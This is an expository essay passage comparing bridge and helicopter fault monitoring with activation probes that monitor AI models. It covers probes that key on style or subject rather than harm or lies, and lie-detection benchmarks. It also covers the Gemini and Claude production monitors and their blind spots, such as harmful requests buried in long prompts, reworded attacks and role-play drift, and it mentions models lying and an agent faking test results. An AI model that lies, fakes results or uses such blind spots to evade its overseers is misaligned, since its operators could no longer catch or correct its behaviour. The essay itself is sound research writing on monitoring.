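The remaining option is to measure something that weather barely affects. When a bridge vibrates in one mode, its strain mode shape describes how much each part stretches, rather than how far it moves. *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* (2023) reports that these shapes can be almost insensitive to temperature. That seems plausible, since warming the whole bridge lowers its stiffness fairly evenly, whereas a crack changes the strain around one spot. Measuring the shapes requires a dense set of sensors, and the railway bridge in that study had eighty, spread along four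 optical fibres.

### Borrowing data from similar structures

All these corrections need data from the same structure when it was healthy. Identifying a type of damage also requires examples of that damage, which few structures can supply. In their 2025 review, Farrar and colleagues argue that data-based methods stalled for this reason. They say a new age of the field began with population-based monitoring, which pools data from many structures.

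The simplest population is a set of near-identical structures, such as a wind farm with 50 turbines of the same model. If one tower's frequency falls on a cold morning while its neighbours' frequencies rise, the weather is an unlikely cause. If one turbine cracks, engineers can use its data as an example of cracking when they monitor the other 49.

Bridges are rarely identical, so engineers have to put their data on a common scale before using one bridge's data to monitor another. Suppose bridge A's frequency fell from 4.00 to 3.80 cycles per second when it cracked, and healthy bridge B vibrates at 6.00. The same 5% fall would take B to 5.70, which the monitor could use as a warning level. This assumes that a crack would have the same relative effect on B. If B's design makes it likely to crack where it hardly bends in its first mode of vibration, the frequency might never fall to 5.70, and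 the monitor would miss the crack.

B also needs its own healthy baseline, and its response to temperature may have a different slope. Similar structures can also share a weakness. If all 50 towers have the same bad weld and weaken together, comparing each with its neighbours removes the effect of the damage from the readings along with the effect of the weather.

### When a probe reads the subject

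A probe can respond to the subject or style of a text instead of the fault it is meant to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious requests, each on one published collection of malicious requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on unseen requests from the same two collections. On two other collections of malicious requests, they recognised at most 43%, and one probe on Llama-3.1-70B recognised about 0.5%. This drop is much larger than the robot probe's when the disturbance changed.

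Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o turn the malicious requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of them as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classed at least 83% as harmless. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

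The probes had apparently learned the style of one collection. The models probably contained the information the probes needed, because they classified at least 96% of requests correctly when the researchers asked them to. But training did not require the probes to use that information, because they could get a perfect score by telling the two collections apart.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got much better results from more varied data. They trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's response could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o generated about 8,000 training examples in different tones, lengths, languages and styles, and the researchers removed those that a word-counting classifier could label too easily. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, which included medical transcripts, mental health conversations, records of AI tool use and hostile prompts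 in several languages.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised this to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports weaker performance at a strict threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model. The tests also left out ambiguous cases, which a real monitor would have to judge.

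The two experiments use different measures, which exaggerates the contrast. If every score falls by the same amount in a new setting, accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall sharply while AUROC stays the same. The targets also differ. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends largely on its subject, so a probe for high stakes can legitimately rely on the subject. Single words can still mislead it, as when it flagged a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit. Its success on six datasets doesn't show that a deception probe would do as well, because people can lie or tell the truth about any subject.

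### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests lie detectors on lies with different subjects and motives. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes several of these datasets. In one, a model instructed to persuade the user makes false claims about itself, for example about whether it is a human or an AI. In another, a model chooses an answer that it has shown it believes is wrong, because the user seems to want help with a weapon.

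*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard probes were close to guessing on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The hardest dataset consists of replies about whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. On that dataset, one probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the replies well but detected none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

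A high score on this dataset can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were claims not to know the answer, so a rule that flags every such claim has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies with identical wording: "I do not know the answer." This is like comparing two bridge readings taken at the same temperature.

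On Llama, with the wording held constant, directions based on deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions. A direction based on what the model knew worked better. The researchers placed the same scripted denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. It may also partly reflect other differences between the two sets of questions, which a text classifier could tell apart 95% of the time.

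### Correcting a probe

Engineers can monitor a structure using a feature that weather doesn't affect. Similarly, an AI monitor can be trained on data in which the fault and the distraction are uncorrelated. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show what this can achieve. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, most existing probes separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94.

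Every false answer followed an instruction to play a role, and every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the role-playing instruction, the score of Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Many probes seemed to be detecting whether the model had followed its instructions. In another test, the model had to answer in square brackets, and the two possible answers were a correct sum in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Almost every existing probe tended to score the wrong sum as more truthful.

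The researchers trained a new linear probe on true and false statements, plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Answering those questions truthfully meant disobeying the instructions, so obedience no longer helped the probe. It scored 0.976 on the role-playing test with shared instructions and did not fall below 0.90 on any of the three models. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but this is less impressive because the training data targeted the same problem.

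The method works only for distractions someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for known distractions almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.17 on role-playing with shared instructions, so something else must have caused the low score. Broader data may help with distractions nobody has identified. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes improved on new agent tasks as they added training examples from each of 28 families.

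Hollinsworth and colleagues also subtract a shared trend. They add a question to the end of a conversation, such as whether the model answered truthfully, then run the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two scores. If a long or unusual conversation raises both scores equally, the subtraction cancels the effect. But it doesn't remove every effect of length. On one set of long coding tasks, general questions about misbehaviour still caused false alarms, and the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

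### After a model update

A bridge's baseline can last for years, but a developer may replace a model within months. The new version's activations may have a different average or spread, even if the probe's direction still represents the same concept. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless replies are normally distributed, and the alarm threshold is two standard deviations above the average, which gives a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If an update raises all the scores by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, the rate rises to 6.7%, so false alarms almost triple although the model is behaving no worse.

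Some indirect evidence suggests that the broad layout of activations survives training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations as it played 275 roles and identified the main dimensions along which the roles differed. When they ran the same responses through Gemma 2 27B before and after it was trained to follow instructions, these dimensions were nearly identical. This makes it plausible that a probe's direction could survive a smaller update, but it doesn't show that the old threshold would still be right.

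Resetting the threshold is much easier than monitoring a bridge through another winter, because the developer can run stored harmless conversations through the new model in hours and compare the scores. Checking recall is harder because it requires examples of lies, and a reply that was a lie from the old model may not be a lie from the new one. For example, a stored reply that denies knowing a chemical formula is a lie from the new model only if that model knows the formula.

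A developer can also treat different models as a population, though this approach has limits similar to those for bridges. Lu and colleagues found that the most important dimension ordered the roles similarly in models from three developers, with correlations above 0.92, but the third dimension in Gemma was almost unrelated to the third in the other two. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt their role-play direction for each of the four models on Liars' Bench. It beat probes trained on a single dataset on three of the models but failed on Qwen. A method that works on one model is therefore worth trying on a new one, but the developer still has to test the result there.

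### Drift over a conversation

Activations also change within a single conversation. The Assistant Axis is the direction from a model's average activations when it plays other roles to its average activations as its normal assistant character. Lu and colleagues tracked models along this axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models stayed close to the assistant's normal range when they helped with code or writing, and moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI.

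Most of this movement looks more like the effect of weather on a structure than like accumulating damage. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). If the user goes back to asking about code, the activations may well go back too. A monitor built to treat the whole conversation as one steady drift would give misleading results.

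But for a language model, a change in conditions can itself be dangerous. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one exchange and made a harmful request in the next. The further the role had moved the activations from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. A developer who subtracted the effect of the role, as engineers subtract the effect of temperature, could therefore remove part of the warning sign. Position on the axis is still an imprecise warning sign, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

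Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe's scores can even reverse. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, and included cases in which the user had declared an "opposite day" so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the model was following instructions. After they replayed a conversation in which the assistant made mystical claims about chakras, the probe on Gemma 3 27B scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect on questions about consciousness.

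The model's own answers changed as well. It answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none afterwards. The probe may still have been tracking what the model treated as true in its new role. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues compare a statement with what the normal assistant would believe, so the probe failed by their definition. An operator who wants to protect users from false claims would probably agree.

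The probe's scores for answers to general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. An operator who checked the probe mid-conversation with a standard set of such questions would therefore miss that it had reversed on the subject under discussion. To catch the reversal, the check has to include questions on that subject. The subject alone doesn't explain the reversal, because clearly fictional stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently played a part.

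### Causes instead of correlations

One possible remedy is to monitor features that help cause the behaviour rather than ones that only accompany it. A malicious request can be written in any style, so style is an unreliable clue. But if a model has to use a particular internal feature to produce a harmful answer, that feature should be present whatever the style or subject.

Researchers can look for such features by changing candidates and observing the effect on behaviour. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations from moving too far from the assistant's end of the axis, harmful responses to prompts designed to change the model's character fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of ability did not drop. This is evidence that the axis influences harmful behaviour but, as with Angell and colleagues' steering, it doesn't show that a probe on the axis would make a better monitor.

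Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the activations in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A feature can evidently be causal in one context and work differently in another, which is a reason to doubt that causal features make better monitors. Researchers could test this by choosing one set of features by intervention and another by correlation, using the same training data, and comparing their recall on new subjects and late in long conversations at the same false-positive rate.

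## Monitoring bridges and helicopters in service

In service, unlike in tests with planted damage, engineers have to guess which faults are likely and choose sensors to match. Part of a bridge in Dresden collapsed after decades of inspections because nobody had installed sensors that could detect its fault. Two helicopters lost their rotors over the North Sea although both carried sensors for gearbox damage.

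### The collapse of the Carola Bridge

The Carola Bridge carried cars and trams over the Elbe on three parallel decks, a, b and c. A tram crossed deck c at 2:51 a.m. on 11 September 2024. Seven minutes later, about 100 metres of that deck fell into the river with nobody on it, according to TÜV NORD's *Bridges under scrutiny* (2025).

In the Carola Bridge, as in the Brandenburg bridge, bundles of stretched steel wires called tendons ran through ducts and held the concrete in compression. The final report, the City of Dresden's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), names hydrogen-induced stress corrosion cracking as the single cause. Corrosion in acidic moisture releases hydrogen at the surface of the steel, which makes the steel brittle, and it cracks under tension. Galvanotechnik's *Corrosion of the Carola Bridge* explains that this requires a susceptible type of steel, high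 tension and moisture with a pH below 5, of which a few drops are enough.

All three were probably present during construction in the early 1970s. Builders had to leave many of the tendons in the roadway slab partly stretched, in ducts not yet filled with protective grout, while they built the next part of the bridge. The hardening concrete gave off heat, and water probably condensed inside the ducts. Investigators later found mortar on a few of the fracture surfaces, so those wires must have broken before or during grouting. The alkaline grout then stopped the corrosion but could not repair the cracks, which grew under fifty years of passing trams.

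Bridgeweb reports that more than 68% of the tendons in the fallen section were severely damaged. At the cross-section where the deck broke, most tendons in the roadway slab had no more than a fifth of their steel intact.

The weather probably helped break the last wires. After two hot weeks, the air cooled sharply that night while the river kept the underside of the bridge warm. The top of the deck shortened, which bent the ends of its spans upwards and put more load on the damaged tendons above one pier. Trams pushed the deck back down, and more wires broke. Finally, the beam joining deck c to deck b tore off, and deck c fell.

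### Why inspections missed the damage

German engineers examine every bridge closely once every six years, with simpler checks in between. The 2023 inspection of the Carola Bridge found that it needed repairs but was in no immediate danger. Researchers knew by the late 1990s that the bridge's type of steel was risky, and the federal transport ministry listed it as endangered in 2011.

For such bridges, engineers relied on visible cracks as a leading indicator. As wires fail, the remaining steel should stretch, and the concrete should crack widely enough for an inspector to notice before the bridge collapses. A 1996 calculation showed that the Carola Bridge would give this warning.

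The calculation was wrong for two reasons. The deck above the pier contained so much steel that losing a few wires hardly stretched the rest. The beam between the decks also transferred some of deck c's load to deck b as deck c weakened, which may have prevented a collapse for years but also kept the cracks narrow.

There were some outward signs, but engineers had a harmless explanation for them. In 2000 inspectors recorded fine cracks across the roadway slab. One joint had been sagging since 1983, and engineers estimated it had dropped about 30 cm by 1993. They attributed the cracks and the sagging to creep, the slow deformation of concrete under constant load. Galvanotechnik considers this plausible given what they knew. Because of the 1996 calculation, they also expected much wider cracks if the steel was failing. Cracks running along the tendons may have been another sign, since engineers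 have linked such cracks to broken wires on other bridges. Investigators have not fully explained the ones found here.

Engineers could measure the force in 121 of the bolts at the bridge's joints, and from 2004 they tracked the gap at the sagging joint. The bolt forces fell more and more slowly over the years, which was also consistent with creep. Temperature changes moved the joint by as much as 65 mm within a day and a half, while a passing tram pushed it down by at most 12 mm. More measurements of this kind would probably not have helped. The Dresden public prosecutor's office reports in *Einsturz der Carolabrücke in Dresden* (2026) that the damaged bridge deformed much as an undamaged one would have. The office found no evidence of a crime.

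The bridge's long service was misleading too, because the bridge became weaker with every broken wire. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes a constant risk of failure, would give it a 98% chance of standing for another year based on its 50 years of service alone.

After the collapse, an official of the Association of German Engineers argued that the inspection cycle seems effective because Germany has about 130,000 bridges and few incidents. The cycle probably does work for faults that inspectors can see. But only a few of the bridges contain this type of steel, so the overall safety record is weak evidence about them. Manfred Curbach, a bridge engineer at TU Dresden, says the Carola Bridge was the first bridge with this steel to fail without the expected cracks.

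### Listening for breaking wires

Steffen Marx, who led the investigation, concluded that ordinary inspection could not have predicted the collapse. TU Dresden's *Expert opinion on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024) reports Marx's view that measuring acoustic emissions is the only way to detect such damage.

As at Brandenburg, sensors on the concrete pick up the burst of sound from a snapping wire. These passive sensors send out no signal of their own. According to the German Society for Non-Destructive Testing (DGZfP, 2022), they often record frequencies from 20 kHz upwards, above the range of human hearing.

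Software locates the break from the difference in arrival times. Suppose two sensors are a distance L apart, the wire breaks somewhere on the line between them, and sound travels through the concrete at speed v. If the sound reaches the first sensor a time Δt before the second, the distance from the first sensor to the break is

x = (L − vΔt)/2

If two sensors are 10 metres apart, and the sound of a break travels at 4,000 metres per second and reaches one sensor a thousandth of a second before the other, the break is 3 metres from the first sensor it reaches.

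A wire makes this sound only when it breaks, so the system can't detect wires that broke before it was installed. Suppose a cross-section has 100 wires, the bridge needs 40 of them to stay up, and the sensors have recorded ten breaks. If all the wires were intact at installation, 90 remain, which is 50 more than the bridge needs. If 50 had already broken, only 40 remain and the next break could bring the bridge down. The recordings would be the same in both cases. Engineers have to open some of the ducts and examine the wires to find out which is true.

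It is uncertain how much warning acoustic monitoring would have given at the Carola Bridge. Japan's highway authority began testing the technique in 2001 and British guidance included it in 2006, so it was available by 2011, when the ministry listed the steel. A system installed that year would have missed all the earlier breaks. But even a few new ones would have been hard to explain as creep, and would probably have persuaded engineers to open the ducts. How early they would have done so depends on how many wires broke in the last years, and the fracture surfaces show only that many breaks were old and others fresh.

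After the collapse, the waterways authority closed a stretch of the Elbe because more of the bridge might fall (WSA Elbe, *Schifffahrtspolizeiliche Anordnung Nr. DD03/2024*, 2024). The city then had acoustic sensors installed on decks a and b. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) report that the sensors detected wire breaks on both decks, and describe how the monitoring supported several decisions.

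The first decision was to let ships pass under the bridge again temporarily, although engineers could not show by calculation that the decks met the required safety standard. Monitoring could show whether the decks were getting worse, but not how close they already were to collapse, so the decision still carried some risk.

The second decision was to demolish both decks. Ritter and colleagues attribute it to the detected breaks and examinations of the structure. The breaks may have confirmed the decision more than they prompted it, because Marx had already called for demolition in December 2024, when the city was still preparing to install the system. By then, investigators had found cracks in 25 of 37 wire samples from the bridge. They had also considered loading the decks to test their strength, but rejected this because brittle steel might have failed without warning.

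The monitoring helped protect workers preparing the weakened decks for demolition. Engineers also installed emergency supports, so the workers' safety did not depend on the alarm alone.

The collapse also led to special inspections and monitoring at 19 similar bridges in Saxony. The authorities closed the Elbe bridge at Bad Schandau as a costly precaution after one of these inspections, not because of the monitoring. Later tests found the bridge's steel and concrete in better condition than feared, and according to Stadt Bad Schandau, it is stable under its current restrictions.

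### Two failed helicopter gearboxes

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor came off a Super Puma helicopter (G-REDL) flying from an oil platform to Aberdeen. On 29 April 2016, the same thing happened to a helicopter of a closely related model (LN-OJF) near the Norwegian island of Turøy, and all 13 people aboard died. In both cases, a gear inside the main rotor gearbox had cracked through.

The broken part was one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear and help reduce the engines' high speed to the rotor's slower speed. Each planet gear turns on a ring of rollers that press against its inner surface. As it wears, this surface usually sheds flakes of steel, which is called spalling. The designers assumed that spalling would give plenty of warning before a gear broke.

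The gearbox has chip detectors, magnetic plugs in the oil's path that catch the flakes. A detector with a warning circuit has a gap of about 2.3 mm. One large flake or several small ones can bridge the gap and complete the circuit, which sends a signal. Mechanics also inspect the plugs by eye. A second system measures vibration, and its software reduces the measurements to numbers called condition indicators, which mechanics can compare from flight to flight.

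In 2009 mechanics found a metal particle on a Super Puma's chip detector 36 flying hours before the accident, according to the British investigation (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*). They did not recognise it as a sign that a planet gear was failing, and because of a misunderstanding between the operator and the manufacturer, nobody opened the gearbox. The manufacturer had fitted a ring of magnets below the planet gears to keep debris out of the rest of the gearbox. The magnets also kept debris away from the main chip detector, so more particles might have reached a detector without them.

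The vibration system gave no warning in 2009. A single sensor covered both sets of planet gears, and vibration from a bearing is weak and fades with distance. The system had 98 condition indicators for these gears and their bearings, but only 18 had alarm thresholds, none of them for bearings. Adding thresholds would not have been enough. GE Aviation reanalysed the data after the accident, using a method that compares each helicopter with the rest of the fleet, and found nothing unusual in the vibration of the gear that broke.

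### A crack that shed too little metal

After the 2009 accident, the manufacturer removed the ring of magnets, and mechanics followed stricter rules for inspecting particles. The manufacturer and the European regulator considered these changes adequate. Investigators had not recovered the part of the gear where the crack began, so they could not establish exactly how it started. But Jarvis and Sleight had raised the possibility that a crack could grow below the surface without being detected.

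A crack grew that way in 2016. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) uses the recovered fragments to trace its path. The crack began at a microscopic pit on the surface where the rollers ran. Pressure from the rollers drove it below the surface, through the gear's hardened outer layer. It then changed direction and entered the softer steel beneath, where the repeated flexing of the gear's rim drove it outwards to the teeth.

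The gear shed about 28 square millimetres of flakes. Mechanics had to remove a gearbox if they found 50 square millimetres in total, or a single flake above a certain size. But tests had shown that the chip detectors caught only 12% of the debris. Unless one large flake reached a plug, the gear would have had to shed about 417 square millimetres (50/0.12), 15 times as much as it did, before mechanics found enough to remove the gearbox. Mechanics inspected the plugs six times in the gearbox's last 260 flight hours and found no metal.

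The vibration data showed no trend either. The board concluded that the system could not detect this kind of fracture.

The crack may also have grown too fast to allow a long warning. The manufacturer had taken the gearbox apart 260 flight hours before the accident and apparently found nothing wrong with the planet gears, so the board assumes the crack developed after that. In a laboratory test on a similar kind of crack in a different steel, the slow early stage took up 80% of the life, and growth then accelerated. The board did not estimate how long either stage lasted in the helicopter.

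How reassuring it is when a monitor raises no alarm depends on the fault. With recall R and false-positive rate F, silence changes the odds of a fault as follows:

odds after no alarm = odds before × (1 − R)/(1 − F)

Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 90% of gears that shed a lot of metal, but only 5% of cracks that shed little. When it raises no alarm, the odds of the first kind of fault fall to about a tenth of what they were, while the odds of the second fall by only 4%. A mechanic who treats six clean inspections as proof of a healthy gearbox is applying evidence about the first kind of fault to the second.

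Gears already removed from service could have provided better evidence. Fewer than 10% of these planet gears reached their intended operating life, because mechanics rejected the rest earlier for pits, dents or corrosion. The manufacturer did not routinely examine the rejected gears for hidden damage. It had cut open two badly spalled gears, removed in 2005 and 2009. Photographs showed cracks running inwards past the hardened layer, but the manufacturer's laboratory noticed nothing unusual when it first examined them.

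After the second accident, the manufacturer introduced a new magnetic plug that raised the share of debris caught from 12% to 50%. It also stopped using gears with bearings from the supplier whose bearings were in both broken gears, and reduced the gears' maximum life from 1,650 flight hours to 1,100. LN-OJF's gearbox had flown 1,340 hours. If the crack began in the last 260 of those hours, the new limit would have retired the gear before the crack started or at most 20 hours after. A limit on flight hours could therefore have prevented an accident that the sensors could not, although the manufacturer chose this limit with hindsight.

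The board doubted that anyone could design a warning system for such parts that was efficient enough and gave enough warning. It recommended that regulators require gearboxes in which no internal failure is catastrophic.

### How often monitors are right

Few published figures show how often monitors in service detect real faults. In *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), the UK Civil Aviation Authority distinguishes a false alert, which needs no further action after investigation, from a false alarm, which leads to unnecessary maintenance. To measure how often either occurs, someone has to follow up every alert and record what they found.

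Analysts often don't find out what condition a removed part was in. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes two trials of GE Aviation's analysis method on a working helicopter fleet. The authority considers the method effective and practical. But Jarvis and Sleight write that GE could not obtain a single workshop report on the gearboxes that operators removed because of unusual vibration or metal debris. Without those reports, it was often impossible to tell what a change in vibration meant for the part.

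The authority also believes that vibration monitoring has played a major role in reducing accidents over the North Sea since the early 1990s. That is plausible, but the fact that accidents fell after operators introduced monitoring doesn't show how much of the fall it caused.

The evidence is clearer for one fault, spalling on the inner surface of a planet gear. After the 2009 accident, a review of vibration data from known cases found no change in any of them, so the vibration system's recall for that fault on that type of helicopter was apparently zero. The review could not measure how often chip detectors miss a fault, because metal debris had revealed every one of these cases. A gear that cracked without shedding much metal would not have been among them.

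Monitoring can also fail when the sensor works but nobody interprets its data correctly, and a test of the sensor alone would miss this failure. In December 2016, the monitoring system on another North Sea helicopter recorded a series of excessive vibration readings from a tail rotor bearing. According to *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, an engineer noticed an anomaly during maintenance that night but did not identify the excessive readings, and the helicopter had an accident the next day.

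Without measured rates, manufacturers have to estimate. For the planet gears that stayed in service after 2016, the manufacturer estimated the chance of an undetected failure at 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This estimate included experience with an older model with a different gearbox design. Without that experience, the figure would have been 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than six times as high. The Norwegian board argued that experience with the older model should not be transferred directly to the newer ones.

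Service records for acoustic monitoring of bridges are probably even scarcer, because few bridges have it. Germany's inspection standard makes no provision for continuous monitoring, and Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *A Cost-Effective Solution for Monitoring Aging Infrastructure* (2026) says that specialised sensors cost 10 to 100 times as much as adapted car sensors. The wire-cutting test at Brandenburg measured detection on a bridge closed to traffic. To measure it on a bridge in use, engineers would have to compare years of recordings with the condition of the wires at demolition. Fresh breaks at the Carola Bridge were shiny and old ones dark, so engineers could at least partly distinguish breaks that the sensors should have recorded from those that happened before the sensors were installed.

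## Monitoring AI models in service

Activation probes have a much shorter service history than chip detectors, and companies have published little about their use. The two best-documented systems date from January 2026, and both monitor users rather than the model. Google DeepMind's system looks for people seeking Gemini's help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's looks for people seeking Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

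### Harmful requests in long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a probe that reads one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes a user's prompt. Requests about computer security are hard to monitor because a request for help with an attack can look much like a request for help stopping one, and both look like ordinary programming.

Prompts can also be very long, since Gemini accepts about a million tokens. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because the activations for long ones didn't fit in their chips' memory and training on them cost 22 times as much. They tested the probes on harmful requests surrounded by a lot of harmless code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of these requests.

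Averaging scores across tokens hides a short request in a long prompt, just as it would hide a five-token lie in a long reply. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of the long attacks. Using the highest scores instead lets stray high scores cause false alarms. One such design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

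As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0, harmless tokens usually score −1, and tokens in a harmful passage score 3. With equal weights, a stray harmless token that scores 5 among nine ordinary ones gives an average of −0.4, which is too low to trigger the alarm, while the harmful passage averages 3 and triggers it. The table compares this probe with the simple one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text and was told to look for attacks.

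| Error | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to be hard to recognise, while Flash missed 21%. The probe's false alarms also mostly affect people who ask about security for legitimate reasons.

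To compare the detectors, the researchers combined the error rates into one score, where lower is better and flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. Flash scored 2.04% and the chosen probe 2.64%. The researchers write that another of their probes outperformed every language model they tried, but it scored 2.50% in their own results, behind both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probes' scores are still impressive, because a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

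Pairing the two detectors worked better than using either alone. As in McKenzie and colleagues' system, the probe passes only its uncertain cases to the language model. The pair scored higher than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, and did best when the probe passed on about 8% of the prompts. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. Google has since used these findings to put probes into Gemini products, where error rates may differ from those on the test sets.

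### Two stages for Claude

Anthropic's system developed from a prototype that used separate language models to check prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that begins with a linear probe.

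This probe joins the activations from all the layers into one long list and computes a single weighted sum for each token, so nobody has to pick a layer. Probes that use fewer layers miss more attacks. Using every layer still takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

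The Gemini probe reads only the prompt, but Anthropic's also scores the answer as Claude writes it. That makes training harder, because each training label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, since half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight in training proportional to

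e^z

where z is the probe's score for that token before the sigmoid, averaged over 16 tokens. A passage that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty.

They therefore deliberately trained the probe to detect harm once it appears rather than forecast it. This is sensible for a system that cuts off an answer at the first alarm, because a wrong forecast would interrupt a harmless answer. It also means that the probe's success is not evidence that activations give advance warning.

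If the probe's running average passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, checks the exchange. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.25, so a fairly strong negative score from the classifier can outweigh a mild alarm from the probe. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the combination works well.

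For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flagged.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Anthropic paid people to attack each system, and a jailbreak counts as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

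| System | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, down from 0.073% in the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the prototype's 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

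The evidence that the probe makes the system harder to break is also weak. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the two classifiers without a probe, the expected number would be 1.7, and attackers would find one or none about half the time. The probe probably made monitoring take far less compute without noticeably weakening it.

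A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much the monitor missed, which is what a bridge engineer would ask first. The 0.05% includes both correct refusals and false alarms, and nobody knows how many of the other 99.95% of exchanges were harmful.

### Why harmful requests are easier to detect

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review of both systems, notes that neither deals with misconduct by the model itself. That is a harder problem, partly because the prompt may contain no precursor. A harmful request comes before the harmful answer, so a monitor that reads prompts can act before the model starts writing, but an agent that fakes a test result may have received an ordinary request from its user.

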